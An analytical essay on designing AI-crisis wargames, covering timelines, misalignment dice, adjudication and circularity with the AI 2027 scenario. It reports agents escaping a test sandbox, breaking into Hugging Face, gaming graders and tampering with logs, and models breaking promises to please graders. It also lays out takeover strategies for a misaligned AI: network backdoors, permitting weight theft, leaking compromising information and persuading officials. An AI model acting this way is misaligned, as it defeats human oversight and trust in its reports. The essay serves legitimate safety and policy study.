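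Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was improving at about 65% of the pace forecast in the AI 2027 scenario, based on its measurable predictions. They later raised the figure to about 75%. At that pace, nine months of the scenario would take twelve, and the treaty in the example would have one more round to spare. But in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the same group (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now estimates that the speed-up due to AI itself is five months ahead of the scenario.

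In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such measures make AI look much more capable than it is in ordinary work. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent rate, which would give players six more rounds in a game with three-month rounds.

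Some of the gap may come from the kind of task. Developers can train AI by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it can't check a choice of research direction in the same way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tests included work that depends on judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI research depends heavily on this kind of judgement, human researchers could slow a takeoff even after AI writes all the code, though they may not slow it much if AI can make up for poor judgement by running far more experiments.

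Well-informed people still disagree widely about timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their reactions to METR's assessment of Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many others doubt that anything so dramatic is close. If each round of a game covers three months, Christiano's estimate would give players two to four rounds, and Patel's as many as twelve.

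## How does a game decide whether the AI is misaligned?

Twelve rounds may be plenty if the AI helps its makers but far too few if it works against them. Nobody knows which a future superintelligence would do, so game designers have to choose how to decide. They can write the answer into the script, roll dice for the AI's values before play, let the person playing the AI draw its goals from a wider range, or roll dice at the end to determine whether the AI was safe.

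### Scripts, draws and final rolls

Every group that plays Robot Insurgency faces a rogue AI because RAND wrote one into the second turn. Smith and colleagues say the team "chose to lean into" loss of control because people often describe the potential risk as very large, although its form is unclear. That is a reason to rehearse loss of control, but it doesn't commit RAND to any view of how likely it is.

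The four groups' recommendations are easy to compare because all four faced much the same AI. But the script has no well-behaved AI, so the game can't test whether officials would recognise one. The script also leaves the agents' motives unknown, which gave participants little basis for judging what the agents would do next or whether they would accept a bargain.

In the run that Adler joined, the AI Futures Project rolled dice before play, and the roll made the AI put its own survival first. Adler explains that the team, like many AI researchers, believes nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the first powerful AIs might share human values only by luck. An AI whose values are set at the start can act on them in every round, so a run can show how a misaligned AI might behave while people still have the power to stop it.

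In later runs, the AI player has drawn its goals from a distribution that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two. In the "Optimal China" run, a combination revealed two problems that an openly hostile AI would not have. The AI sought power, but within some ethical limits. A player reported afterwards that the American companies' safety tests missed its misalignment because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. The AI also aimed to follow its developer's published rules, so when a power struggle broke out inside a company, it mattered who was writing the AI's instructions.

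A game that sometimes includes an aligned AI can show players mistakenly distrusting it, which a script like RAND's can't. In another run, the Western AI was aligned but the other players didn't know it. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it held back, and they took this as a sign of misalignment. The AI player said after the game that the aim had been a smooth transition. If the AI is misaligned in every run, suspicion is always correct and players never learn the consequences of distrusting an aligned AI.

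Making the AI misaligned doesn't determine how a game will go. In one exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build superintelligence because they didn't think they could control it. The designers had set the AIs' goals, and the players worked out how AIs with those goals would act.

These methods still require a person of ordinary intelligence to play the part of a superintelligence. *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas* suggests a way around this in the strategy video game StarCraft. A player can build a supercomputer that brings a more skilled player into the match. The new player has some chance of being "aligned", which means it wins only if its creator wins. Otherwise it is "unaligned". The creator therefore has to decide whether to bring in a stronger player who may be an enemy. StarCraft skill is a poor substitute for the ability to persuade a president, but this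 design does give the player in the AI role a real advantage in ability.

Intelligence Rising usually decides whether the AI is misaligned with a safety roll at the end. Until then, not even the facilitator knows whether the AI is safe, so players have to decide how much risk to accept. The drawback is that the AI can't plot, hide or persuade anyone based on its values in earlier turns, because nobody has determined them yet.

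In one group's account of a game, the United States, China and two companies had agreed to stop most research on making AI more capable. Alphabet broke the agreement and tried to build AGI. Alphabet's player reasoned that if somebody was going to build it, it should be the company with the most talent and the most safety research. The US team backed the attempt because it seemed better than letting China win, even though an unsafe system could have killed everyone. One of the US players later found it unnerving to have given up on cooperation so easily.

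Alphabet's attempt failed. China then spent years checking its own system, and a roll of a ten-sided die determined that it was safe. Because a die decided this result, it isn't evidence about AI. The US team's gamble does offer some evidence of how people behave under competitive pressure, but even that depends on an assumption built into the game. The same player complained that the game allowed one side to win or everyone to lose, but had no ending in which all the sides won together.

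A facilitator can also leave the question open. Avin and colleagues reproduce the final state of an early free-form run, set in 2035, in which AGI existed and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%. Real leaders might have to act on information like that, but an analyst couldn't use it to determine whether the players had succeeded.

### Why several winners look more dangerous than one

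According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, each team in Intelligence Rising that builds the most advanced AI rolls separately to determine whether its system is safe, and one unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone. Teams usually have to roll even after reaching an agreement, so a group can cooperate well and still lose.

Suppose each system is safe with probability p, and n teams build one. If the rolls are independent, the chance that every system is safe is

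pⁿ

With p = 0.7, the chance of a good ending is 0.70 with one system but 0.24 with four. If the four teams merged their projects and rolled once, they would nearly triple that chance without any extra safety research.

Independence is a strong assumption, because AI companies read the same papers, hire from the same pool of researchers and train their models in similar ways. If they all use the same method, their systems could all be safe or all be unsafe, depending on whether it has a hidden flaw. In the extreme case, one roll decides for everybody, and the chance of a good ending stays at 0.70 however many teams succeed. Similarly, if China steals an American system and runs an exact copy, a second independent roll for the copy makes little sense, although China might add weaker safeguards.

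The truth is probably somewhere between the extremes, since teams in the game share only part of their safety research. A simple way to represent this is to let c be the chance that one flaw or fix affects every system, so that a single roll settles them all. Otherwise, each team rolls separately. The chance that all the systems are safe is then

c × p + (1 − c) × pⁿ

The table uses p = 0.7. Its last column changes a different rule, so that one safe AI is enough to contain all the unsafe ones.

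| Systems built | All safe, separate rolls | All safe, c = 0.5 | All safe, one shared roll | At least one safe, separate rolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

If a safe AI can protect the world from unsafe ones, having several winners is much better than having one. Intelligence Rising instead assumes that a single unsafe system is enough to cause disaster. This may well be right, since attacking is often easier than defending, but it is an assumption the designers built into the game, not something players discovered.

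So the lesson that several winners are more dangerous than one depends partly on independent rolls and partly on the rule that one failure ruins everything. A better argument is that competition might make each team less careful. If racing cut the chance that a given system is safe from 0.7 to 0.5, the chance of a good ending would fall even with one shared roll. Players can provide some evidence of whether competition makes teams less careful, because they choose how much to spend on safety when a rival is close behind. But the game's designers also have to assume how much that spending improves the odds.

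### How the odds turn into a loss rate

The assumed likelihood of misalignment has a large effect on any overall figure for how often humanity loses. Let q be the probability that the AI is misaligned, a the share of runs that humans lose when it is, and b the share they lose when it isn't. The overall loss rate is

L = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose humans lose 80% of runs with a misaligned AI and 10% of runs with an aligned one. If designers set q, the probability that the AI is misaligned, at 0.9, humans lose 73% of all runs. At 0.1, they lose 17%, even though the players are equally skilled and make the same decisions. A newspaper could report the first game as a warning and the second as a reassurance, although both give the same information about how people cope with either kind of AI.

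Publishing a and b separately solves this, because readers can then put in their own value for q. The designer is then free to choose odds for practical reasons. Flight simulators produce far more engine failures than real flights do, because pilots need the practice. A designer with time for 20 runs will see about 18 misaligned AIs if q is 0.9 but only about two if q is 0.1, which is too few to learn much about how to handle a misaligned AI. High odds on the dice are therefore reasonable for training or research, even if the designer thinks misalignment is unlikely.

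Players who know or guess the odds may act on them. A group that expects nine AIs in ten to be misaligned will probably treat an aligned one with more hostility, as the players did with the Western AI that held back. In that case a and b change along with q, so a reader can't swap in a different probability afterwards. Designers could test this by giving some groups different information about the odds while keeping the AI's actual goals the same.

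### What would justify the odds on the dice?

Expert opinion won't settle how likely the dice should make misalignment. Estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from about 1% to about 99%, which would give loss rates from 11% to 79% if used as q in the formula. But many of these estimates are for a catastrophe, so they already include the chance that people fail to stop the AI. A game that used one for its dice and then let humans lose to the AI in play would count that chance twice. A 10% risk of catastrophe could mean that the AI has a 12.5% chance of being misaligned and would then succeed four times out of five, or that it has a 50% chance and people would stop it four times out of five, and the dice would have to be set differently in each case.

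Experiments on current models provide better evidence. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's behavior and training reinforces whatever scores well. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically.

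In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training, none of which had had safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which the reverse is true. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

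A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. In 14 coding tests, the late versions also sided with the grader more than the early ones did, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

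This is the best reason in the recent evidence to set high odds of misalignment, because it identifies a process that could produce misaligned AI without anyone intending it. Højmark and colleagues also explain why the problem could survive attempts to fix it. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as an aligned one, so training does not push it to change. Punishing bad behaviour may only teach it more about what graders punish. Some models also recognise tests for reward-seeking and give the answer they predict the tester will favour.

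Something similar has happened outside experiments designed to look for it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and wanted the answers. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Some agents already had the right answer but carried on for days because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

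Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a group of agents that nobody had told to work together (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary, Greenblatt says the agents spent several days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

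A sceptic can use much of the same evidence to argue for low odds of misalignment. The o3 versions lacked the safety training that companies normally add, so they show the effects of one stage of training rather than how a finished product behaves. The Hugging Face agents had reduced safeguards. When OpenAI later measured how often a model would attack computer infrastructure during the same kind of hacking test, the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than 100-fold. Some agents also refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing, and the group was so disorganised that its members got in each other's way.

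The agents cheated on a test but showed no sign of wanting to rule the world. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and deceived someone, but no agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its records. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 25. The attempted tampering in July makes this less reassuring, since a more capable agent might succeed.

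Counts of such incidents can't reliably be turned into odds, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble or how many incidents went unreported. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI chose not to disclose one case in which its agents took over a German wiki forum, because it considered the case similar to others it had already published.

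The larger problem is that "misaligned" covers very different things. The probability that an AI will sometimes act against its developers' intentions is already close to 1. But to produce an emergency, most crisis games need something like an AI that would hide its aims for years and then take power from humanity, and none of these incidents comes near to showing one. A designer who cites the milder kind of misalignment to justify the dice is relying on evidence for a much weaker claim than the game needs.

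There are serious arguments that one could lead to the other. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which follows its grader has nothing to guide its behaviour when no grader is present, and that in the extreme it might try to seize control of the reward process. A model might also please its graders only to protect some other goal, in which case it would have no reason to continue once they lost power over it. The paper's experiment can't distinguish these motives, because models with either one behave the same way while the graders are in charge.

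Current evidence supports including misaligned AIs in a game, but it doesn't support any particular probability that an AI will be misaligned. It is a better guide to which kinds of misalignment to include. There is far better evidence for reward-seeking than for a settled wish to survive at humanity's expense, and reward-seeking would make for a different game. An AI player told to win the approval of whoever scores its work might obey perfectly for three rounds, then fake a safety report because the president wanted good news. The human players would fight over who controls the scoring and try to keep their ability to check it.

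Better evidence about motives would help designers write such characters. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate what "motives" lay behind the most serious ones and how training produced them, ideally with independent researchers involved. If investigators kept finding agents that were desperate to pass a test, a designer would have reason to make the power-hungry AI a rarer result on the dice, or a more common one if they found agents that cheated to gain lasting access or avoid modification.

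## Who decides whether a hack, a safety fix or a persuasion attempt works?

Players in an AI crisis game choose what to attempt, and adjudication determines what happens. For example, it determines whether an AI character that wants lasting access to the world's computers manages to break into them, and whether a fix meant to stop it works. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who argues that the adjudicator is a game's dominant player, not a neutral controller, because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality that everyone else sees.

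### One theft under different rules

In the invented game, China tries to steal the weights of an American company's AI model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run it. The Chinese team puts its chance of success at 40%. It has an agent inside the company and excellent hackers, but the company has just tightened its security.

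With fixed rules, the facilitator only has to look up the result. Suppose a theft works whenever the attacker's cyber score is higher than the target's security score. If China has 5 and the company has 4, the theft succeeds every time. Raising the company's score to 5 would make every attempt fail. Real security is rarely this predictable, but the rule lets both teams plan.

Dice bring back the uncertainty. Epstein, who studies crisis exercises at Monash University and the Long Game Project, describes a rule that turns the odds a player claims into a target on a 20-sided die:

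target = (100 − claimed percentage) / 5 + 1

A claimed 40% chance of success gives a target of 13. Each argument for the move adds one to the roll and each one against it subtracts one, up to a total of three either way. The agent and the hackers count in favour and the new security counts against, so China adds one and has to roll at least 12. That is nine chances in 20, or 45%.

This formula gives confident players better odds unless someone challenges their claims. If the Chinese team had claimed 80%, the target would have been 5, and the same theft would have had an 85% chance of success.

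A facilitator who relies on expert judgement can ignore the claim. One who has worked in computer security might think nobody could get such a large file out unnoticed, and rule that guards catch the agent. Another who has recently been reading about break-ins might let the theft succeed. Both could defend their rulings, and the players couldn't tell which was closer to the truth.

Many games mix these methods. In what the US Naval War College calls semi-rigid adjudication, a rule produces the result and the lead adjudicator can overrule it. The facilitator might cut the chance of a successful theft from 45% to 30% because the company keeps its weights on an isolated network. A panel can also set the odds. In a method that Epstein adapts from the wargame designer Tom Mouat, everyone writes down an estimate, all the estimates are revealed at once, and the median is used. If four people put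 the theft at 10%, 35%, 45% and 90%, China has a 40% chance of success. Mouat also recommends recording the spread, which here is more informative than the median.

The ruling changes what every other player faces in the next turn:

| Ruling on the theft | China's position | What the others face |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, unnoticed | Has the same model as the US | The US team keeps planning around a lead it has lost |
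| Succeeds, noticed | Has the same model, and stands accused | The US has a reason to strike Chinese data centres, or to offer a deal |
| Fails, unnoticed | Still behind | China can try again |
| Fails, noticed | Still behind, and stands accused | The company gets guards, and China has less to bargain with |

Being able to try again can matter more than the odds of a single attempt. If China has a 45% chance of stealing the weights each turn, it will have them by the end of a four-turn game 91% of the time. With a 20% chance each turn, it will still have them 59% of the time. A designer who sets low odds because they think weight theft is difficult can still produce a game in which it usually happens.

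The facilitator also has to decide how much a success matters. Even a perfect theft of an American company's model may change little if China lacks the chips to run many copies, or if the company finishes a better model a month later. A single outcome can also have wide effects. In the "Optimal China" run, conventional missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. Taiwan's chip factories then became far more important, because a month of their output was now larger relative to the computing power that remained.

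### Why military games have better tables

In the 1820s, umpires in the Prussian game Kriegsspiel used tables and dice to resolve moves such as a cannon firing at a line of infantry. Tables like these can be checked by testing, since an army can fire a cannon at a target a hundred times and count the hits. By the 1870s many umpires had switched to judgement because the rules were too slow for large operations, but they still had the tables to compare their judgement with. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, a review of 100 works on AI in wargames, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues similarly find that narrow simulations of combat or supply are much easier to build than games that depend on politics and argument, because the state of the game and the effect of each move are often well defined in the simulations.

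Nobody can build a comparable table for the theft of a leading model's weights, because it would need a count of attempts as well as successes. Companies don't publish most attempts and may not notice the best ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 proved that AI can carry out such an attack, but a designer can't work out from one success whether the chance written on the card should be 10% or 60%.

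The odds also go out of date quickly, because AI models improve within months at both attacking and defending, whereas a cannon's range changed little from one year to the next. A game that runs from today's models to superintelligence needs odds for contests between attackers and defences that do not exist yet.

A safety fix is harder to adjudicate than a theft because the players may never find out whether it worked. Suppose half of all fixes work, and the company's tests catch 60% of those that don't. Out of 100 fixes, 50 work and pass the tests, and 20 don't work but still pass. A fix that has passed therefore has a 50 in 70 chance, or 71%, of working. If the facilitator instead rolls a die in front of everyone and announces that the fix worked, the players know for certain, which no company's tests would allow. They may then deploy an AI that they would otherwise have held back. The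 facilitator can avoid this by rolling out of sight and reporting only the test result, but the designer must then also invent the share of failed fixes that the tests catch.

### Rulings on the spot

CSER says that replacing free-form play with written rules for resolving actions made Intelligence Rising more consistent and let people with less expertise run it. In one set of player instructions, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. If an action needs only one success, it has a 56% chance of working with two dice and an 80% chance with four.

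These rules make the dice consistent, but they don't cover what most free-form actions achieve. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that facilitators differed on nationalisation, among other matters. If the US government takes over an AI company, one facilitator might rule that all its researchers carry on working for the state, and another that a third of them resign. That difference could determine whether nationalisation wins or loses the race. Players also remember such rulings, so a US team that has seen nationalisation go well will probably try it again. An analyst comparing the two games might then mistake the effect of the rulings for a difference in the players' beliefs about state control and free enterprise.

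The facilitators' disagreement over how to judge an advanced AI's safety matters even more, because that ruling can end the game for everyone.

Facilitators have little time to make careful rulings. If the facilitator of an AI Futures game spends ten minutes of each half-hour round on rulings, each of a dozen players' moves gets 50 seconds. One person had played both an AI Futures game of more than six hours and a 90-minute AI safety megagame (a game for many teams at once). In both games, they wanted to trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt limited by how little time the game master had for ad hoc calls. They thought they had learned roughly as much from the short game as from the long one. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that extra hours don't help much if each ruling is still rushed.

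Game masters can also change the odds. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes a megagame called The Endgame, in which they can adjust the numbers and add random events during play. This helps when a game stalls or one team gets too far ahead, but the same hack may then have different odds on turn four than on turn two, for reasons only the game master knows.

### Can an AI talk its way to power?

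In AI Futures games, an AI can use persuasion to gain effective control of the world early on, when it is very persuasive but not yet superhuman. A player in "Optimal China" explained that beyond a certain level of AI ability, everyone with any power needs an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs exploit every conflict between the humans they advise. Even if an AI with bad goals obeys its developer's written rules, the people it has influenced can rewrite those rules to suit it. The same player wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games.

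A game can let the person playing the AI try to persuade the person playing the president. But the persuader is then an ordinary human, and the president's player knows that the AI may be hostile and loses nothing real by giving in. If the game uses a die roll or the facilitator's judgment instead, someone has to choose the odds.

Two studies from 2026 can help with the choice. In one, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) asked people in Britain to rate a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence,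 compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. In a game, an AI that writes all of a president's briefings should therefore get a much larger bonus than one that gets five minutes with the president between meetings.

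Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted. This moved opinion by 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question, too little to distinguish from zero, though a broader measure showed a small effect. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

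The hidden chatbot had few chances to raise the subject. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and never with 40% of the people in its group. This explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect on people who did hear its arguments was still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument. People in this group were also somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, so its subtlety didn't fully hide the persuasion.

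Neither experiment tested a chatbot in the position of a president's AI adviser. The president would ask it what to do, so it would have long conversations about the decision at hand and would only have to hide its motive. I think this is closer to the open conversation, in which people could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and still changed their views. But a president has rival advisers and far more at stake than someone answering a survey about basic income.

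A designer could turn 21 percentage points into a bonus of four on a 20-sided die, since each face is worth five points. Whether that leads to a takeover depends on who has to agree. Suppose each of five officials has a 30% chance of approving something the AI wants, and talking to the AI raises this to 51%. If all five have to approve and they decide independently, the AI's chance rises from 0.2% to 3.5%. If any one of them can approve it alone, the chance rises from 83% to 97%. The rule about authority matters far more in this example than the AI's skill, so a game that ends in takeover by persuasion may mostly reflect how easily its rules let one person hand over power.

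Designers also need a rule for how long persuasion lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An adviser can keep talking to a president, but if one successful roll wins the president over for a whole two-year turn of Intelligence Rising, the game's rules make persuasion much more durable than it was in the experiment.

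### Language models as adjudicators

A language model can read a dozen moves and write a ruling on each in seconds, which makes it an attractive replacement for a facilitator who is short of time. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes an early attempt called Snow Globe, a program in which language models can play every part, including the adjudicator. The program gives the adjudicating model all the players' plans and prompts it to combine them into "a cohesive narrative" of what happens next. Hogan and Brennen added the instruction "Include unexpected consequences" to get events that no player had ordered, such as riots.

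Those three words leave a great deal for the model to decide. In the weight theft, it might have a journalist expose the Chinese agent, or give the stolen copy a hidden fault. No designer wrote down how likely either event is, so the odds depend on what the model learned in training, and nobody can check or dispute them before play.

Hogan and Brennen ran a crisis between two invented countries 20 times for each pairing of leaders. War broke out once when both leaders wanted peace above all and 14 times when both would accept a war. The difference is in the right direction, but the model had written the leaders' plans as well as the results, and Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the exact frequencies. Their adjudicator also sometimes added plans that the players had never made. The small models they favoured are now very old, but *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan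 and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project with the CIA that developed the idea further.

Matlin and colleagues think language models suit games in which both players and adjudicators can say anything, which earlier software could not handle. They also list weaknesses that would act as hidden assumptions. Language models tend to escalate in military and diplomatic settings, so a failed theft could lead to war more often than a human facilitator would allow. The models also tend to agree with the user, which would favour players who describe their moves well. Their behaviour can change a good deal depending on whether the instructions describe a "helpful assistant" or a "skeptical critic". In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that 22 models skipped about one in ten of the dice rolls that a role-playing game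 required, and that newer models were not reliably better.

Epstein measured how much such rulings vary, using 378 moves from nine scripted games about the Hugging Face break-in. Each move kept its original die roll while different adjudicators set the difficulty, so any change in the result came from the adjudicator. When Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro set the difficulty freely, running the same model a second time changed 14% to 16% of the results. When the model started from a rule and could adjust it, a second run changed 3% to 6%. Switching from one model to the other added about three percentage points, but nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

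That matters for games like the one by Contrary Research, in which an AI game master resolves five teams' moves in a world inspired by *AI 2027*. The organisers promise that there are no dice and no luck, and that only the quality of each team's strategy counts. If their game master varies as much as Epstein's did, luck still affects the results, but the players can't see it.

Starting from a rule doesn't remove the model's own assumptions. Epstein told both Gemini and Opus to start with the rule's difficulty and adjust it where the arguments justified a change. Gemini kept the rule's difficulty in 93% of its rulings, and Opus kept it in 16%. Models on a panel of four could express doubt by answering "not sure", but none did in 1,511 individual rulings.

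Totals can hide these differences. The panel reversed 40 of the 378 results that the fixed rules had given, but the number of successful moves rose by only eight because most of the changes cancelled out. Which moves changed still matters for a game's conclusions. One finding, that a new generation of AI agents takes up its predecessors' work, rested on 15 rulings. It appeared in six of nine games under the fixed rules and in all nine under the panel, and the count changed for every model that Epstein ran again. Another finding, which rested on 190 rulings, appeared in all nine games under every adjudicator, except in one repeat, when it appeared in eight. Epstein had no correct answers to compare the rulings with, so these results don't show which adjudicator was right. But if a game's main lesson depends on whether one theft succeeded, its organisers could at least rule on that theft several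 times before they report the lesson.

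## Is a game built on a published forecast circular?

Ruling on a theft several times won't reveal a mistake that all the rulings share, such as a wrong forecast of the AI's capabilities. The AI Futures Project takes the forecast for its exercise from *AI 2027*, which drew on similar exercises. An assumption could therefore pass from a game into the forecast and then into the next game, and look better supported each time.

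Using these games as evidence for the forecast's dates would be circular, because the designers gave the players those dates. Researchers can still use the games, without circularity, to study how people might behave if the dates were right. These two uses are easy to confuse because the same group writes the forecast, runs the games and reports on both.

### From games to scenario and back

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They say they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work.

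*AI 2027* says its authors weren't trying to reach any particular ending. They finished the "race" ending first, and it goes terribly for humanity. They then wrote a more hopeful ending, "slowdown", from roughly the same premises. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in *Footnotes* that this was harder because they were now steering a difficult situation towards a good outcome. So the slowdown ending is evidence that its authors could find a way out, but not that real people would probably take it.

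In June 2025, Adler published an account in *Clear-Eyed AI* of a game run at the scenario's pace. Adler mentions that a facilitator from the AI 2027 team guided it, so the forecasters also helped decide what the players' moves achieved.

The whole loop looks like this:

| Step | What it passes on | Does it add information? |
|---|---|---|
| Designers set up the early games | Pace of AI, roles, goals | No, these are the designers' own beliefs |
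| People play them | Plans and decisions | Yes, especially where these surprise the designers |
| Authors write the scenario | Lessons from the games, experts' objections, trends in AI | Yes, from experts and data, though the authors choose what to keep |
| Designers turn the scenario into a game | Pace of AI, OpenBrain's lead, odds that the AI is misaligned | No |
| New people play it | Decisions under those premises | Yes, but less if the players have read the scenario |
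| Authors cite the games to defend or revise the scenario | Those decisions, with the premises underneath | Only what the players added |

The pace of AI progress was a premise of the games. In the exercise that Kokotajlo's group of players tried in November 2024, takeoff happened in 2026 because the designers had set that date. The authors could have learned a lot about presidents and chief executives from twenty-five such games, but nothing about when AI would automate research.

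Even the useful information can mislead the authors if they count it twice. Suppose they start with even odds that a US president would back the leading AI company rather than rein it in. The early games' results are three times as likely if presidents would back the company, so the authors raise the probability to 75% and write a president who does so into the scenario. The next group has read the scenario, and its president backs the company too. If the authors treat this as new evidence of the same strength, they raise the probability to 90%. But if the player was just following the scenario, it should stay at 75%.

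### "In our wargames"

An online discussion of the scenario contains a real example of the last step in the table. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain catches its AI, Agent-4, working against the company, and a committee locks the memory bank that copies of the AI share. A reader asked why Agent-4 would let that happen, since it was in charge of cybersecurity and so could have seen the decision coming. The reader suggested that it might have hidden a way back into the company's network beforehand, let a competitor steal its weights in a way it could later deny, or influenced the committee by leaking details of wrongdoing by employees who favoured safety.

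One of the scenario's authors replied that none of this had happened "in our wargames", but added that the players might have lacked imagination. The author accepted that all three strategies were plausible but doubted that they were low-risk, and called the objection the best the team had received so far. The author also thought the third strategy was close to what the race ending already showed, and therefore saw it as an argument that the slowdown ending was less likely.

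So the author gave the games only a little weight, which seems right. If one group in twenty would think of a particular strategy, the chance that none of 25 groups thinks of it is 0.95 to the 25th power, or 28%. A strategy would have to occur to about one group in nine to have a 95% chance of turning up at least once. Those figures assume that every game put an AI in Agent-4's position, which is unlikely, and they describe human players, not a superintelligence. If the wargames in question were among the 25 behind the scenario, they had helped to shape the story they were being used to defend.

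The exchange is also relevant to the best argument for the games. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a post from October 2025, the AI Futures Project argues that its exercise produces stories that are "roughly in equilibrium", meaning that each actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what everyone else is doing. Someone who has spent the afternoon playing China will probably remember that China would look for ways around a treaty, which an author working alone can easily forget.

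This is an advantage over writing alone. But if Agent-4's player overlooked a better move, the resulting story was not in equilibrium, and nobody in the room would have noticed. A reader of the post also objected that real leaders sometimes act from ego or whim, and cited American tariff policy as an example. A player who sensibly pursues the president's assigned goals could then act quite differently from a real president.

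### The most likely year was not the middle estimate

Adler's group played at the pace of a scenario whose writers thought its dates were probably too early. The writers chose 2027 because it was their mode, the year in which they thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland.

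The mode of a forecast can differ from its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is a 77% chance that AGI arrives after 2027.

AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, helps explain the choice. Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. By publication, every author's median was later than the scenario's timeline. Lifland also describes a trade-off between detail and likelihood. A story with 20 independent details, each 80% likely, has only about a 1% chance of being right in every detail.

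Takeoff speed was a separate estimate, and here the authors did use roughly their median. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything during 2027. According to the scenario's text, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. If each round covers three months, players get four rounds at the estimated speed and 20 if takeoff is five times slower. If it is five times faster, it takes about ten weeks, which is less than one round.

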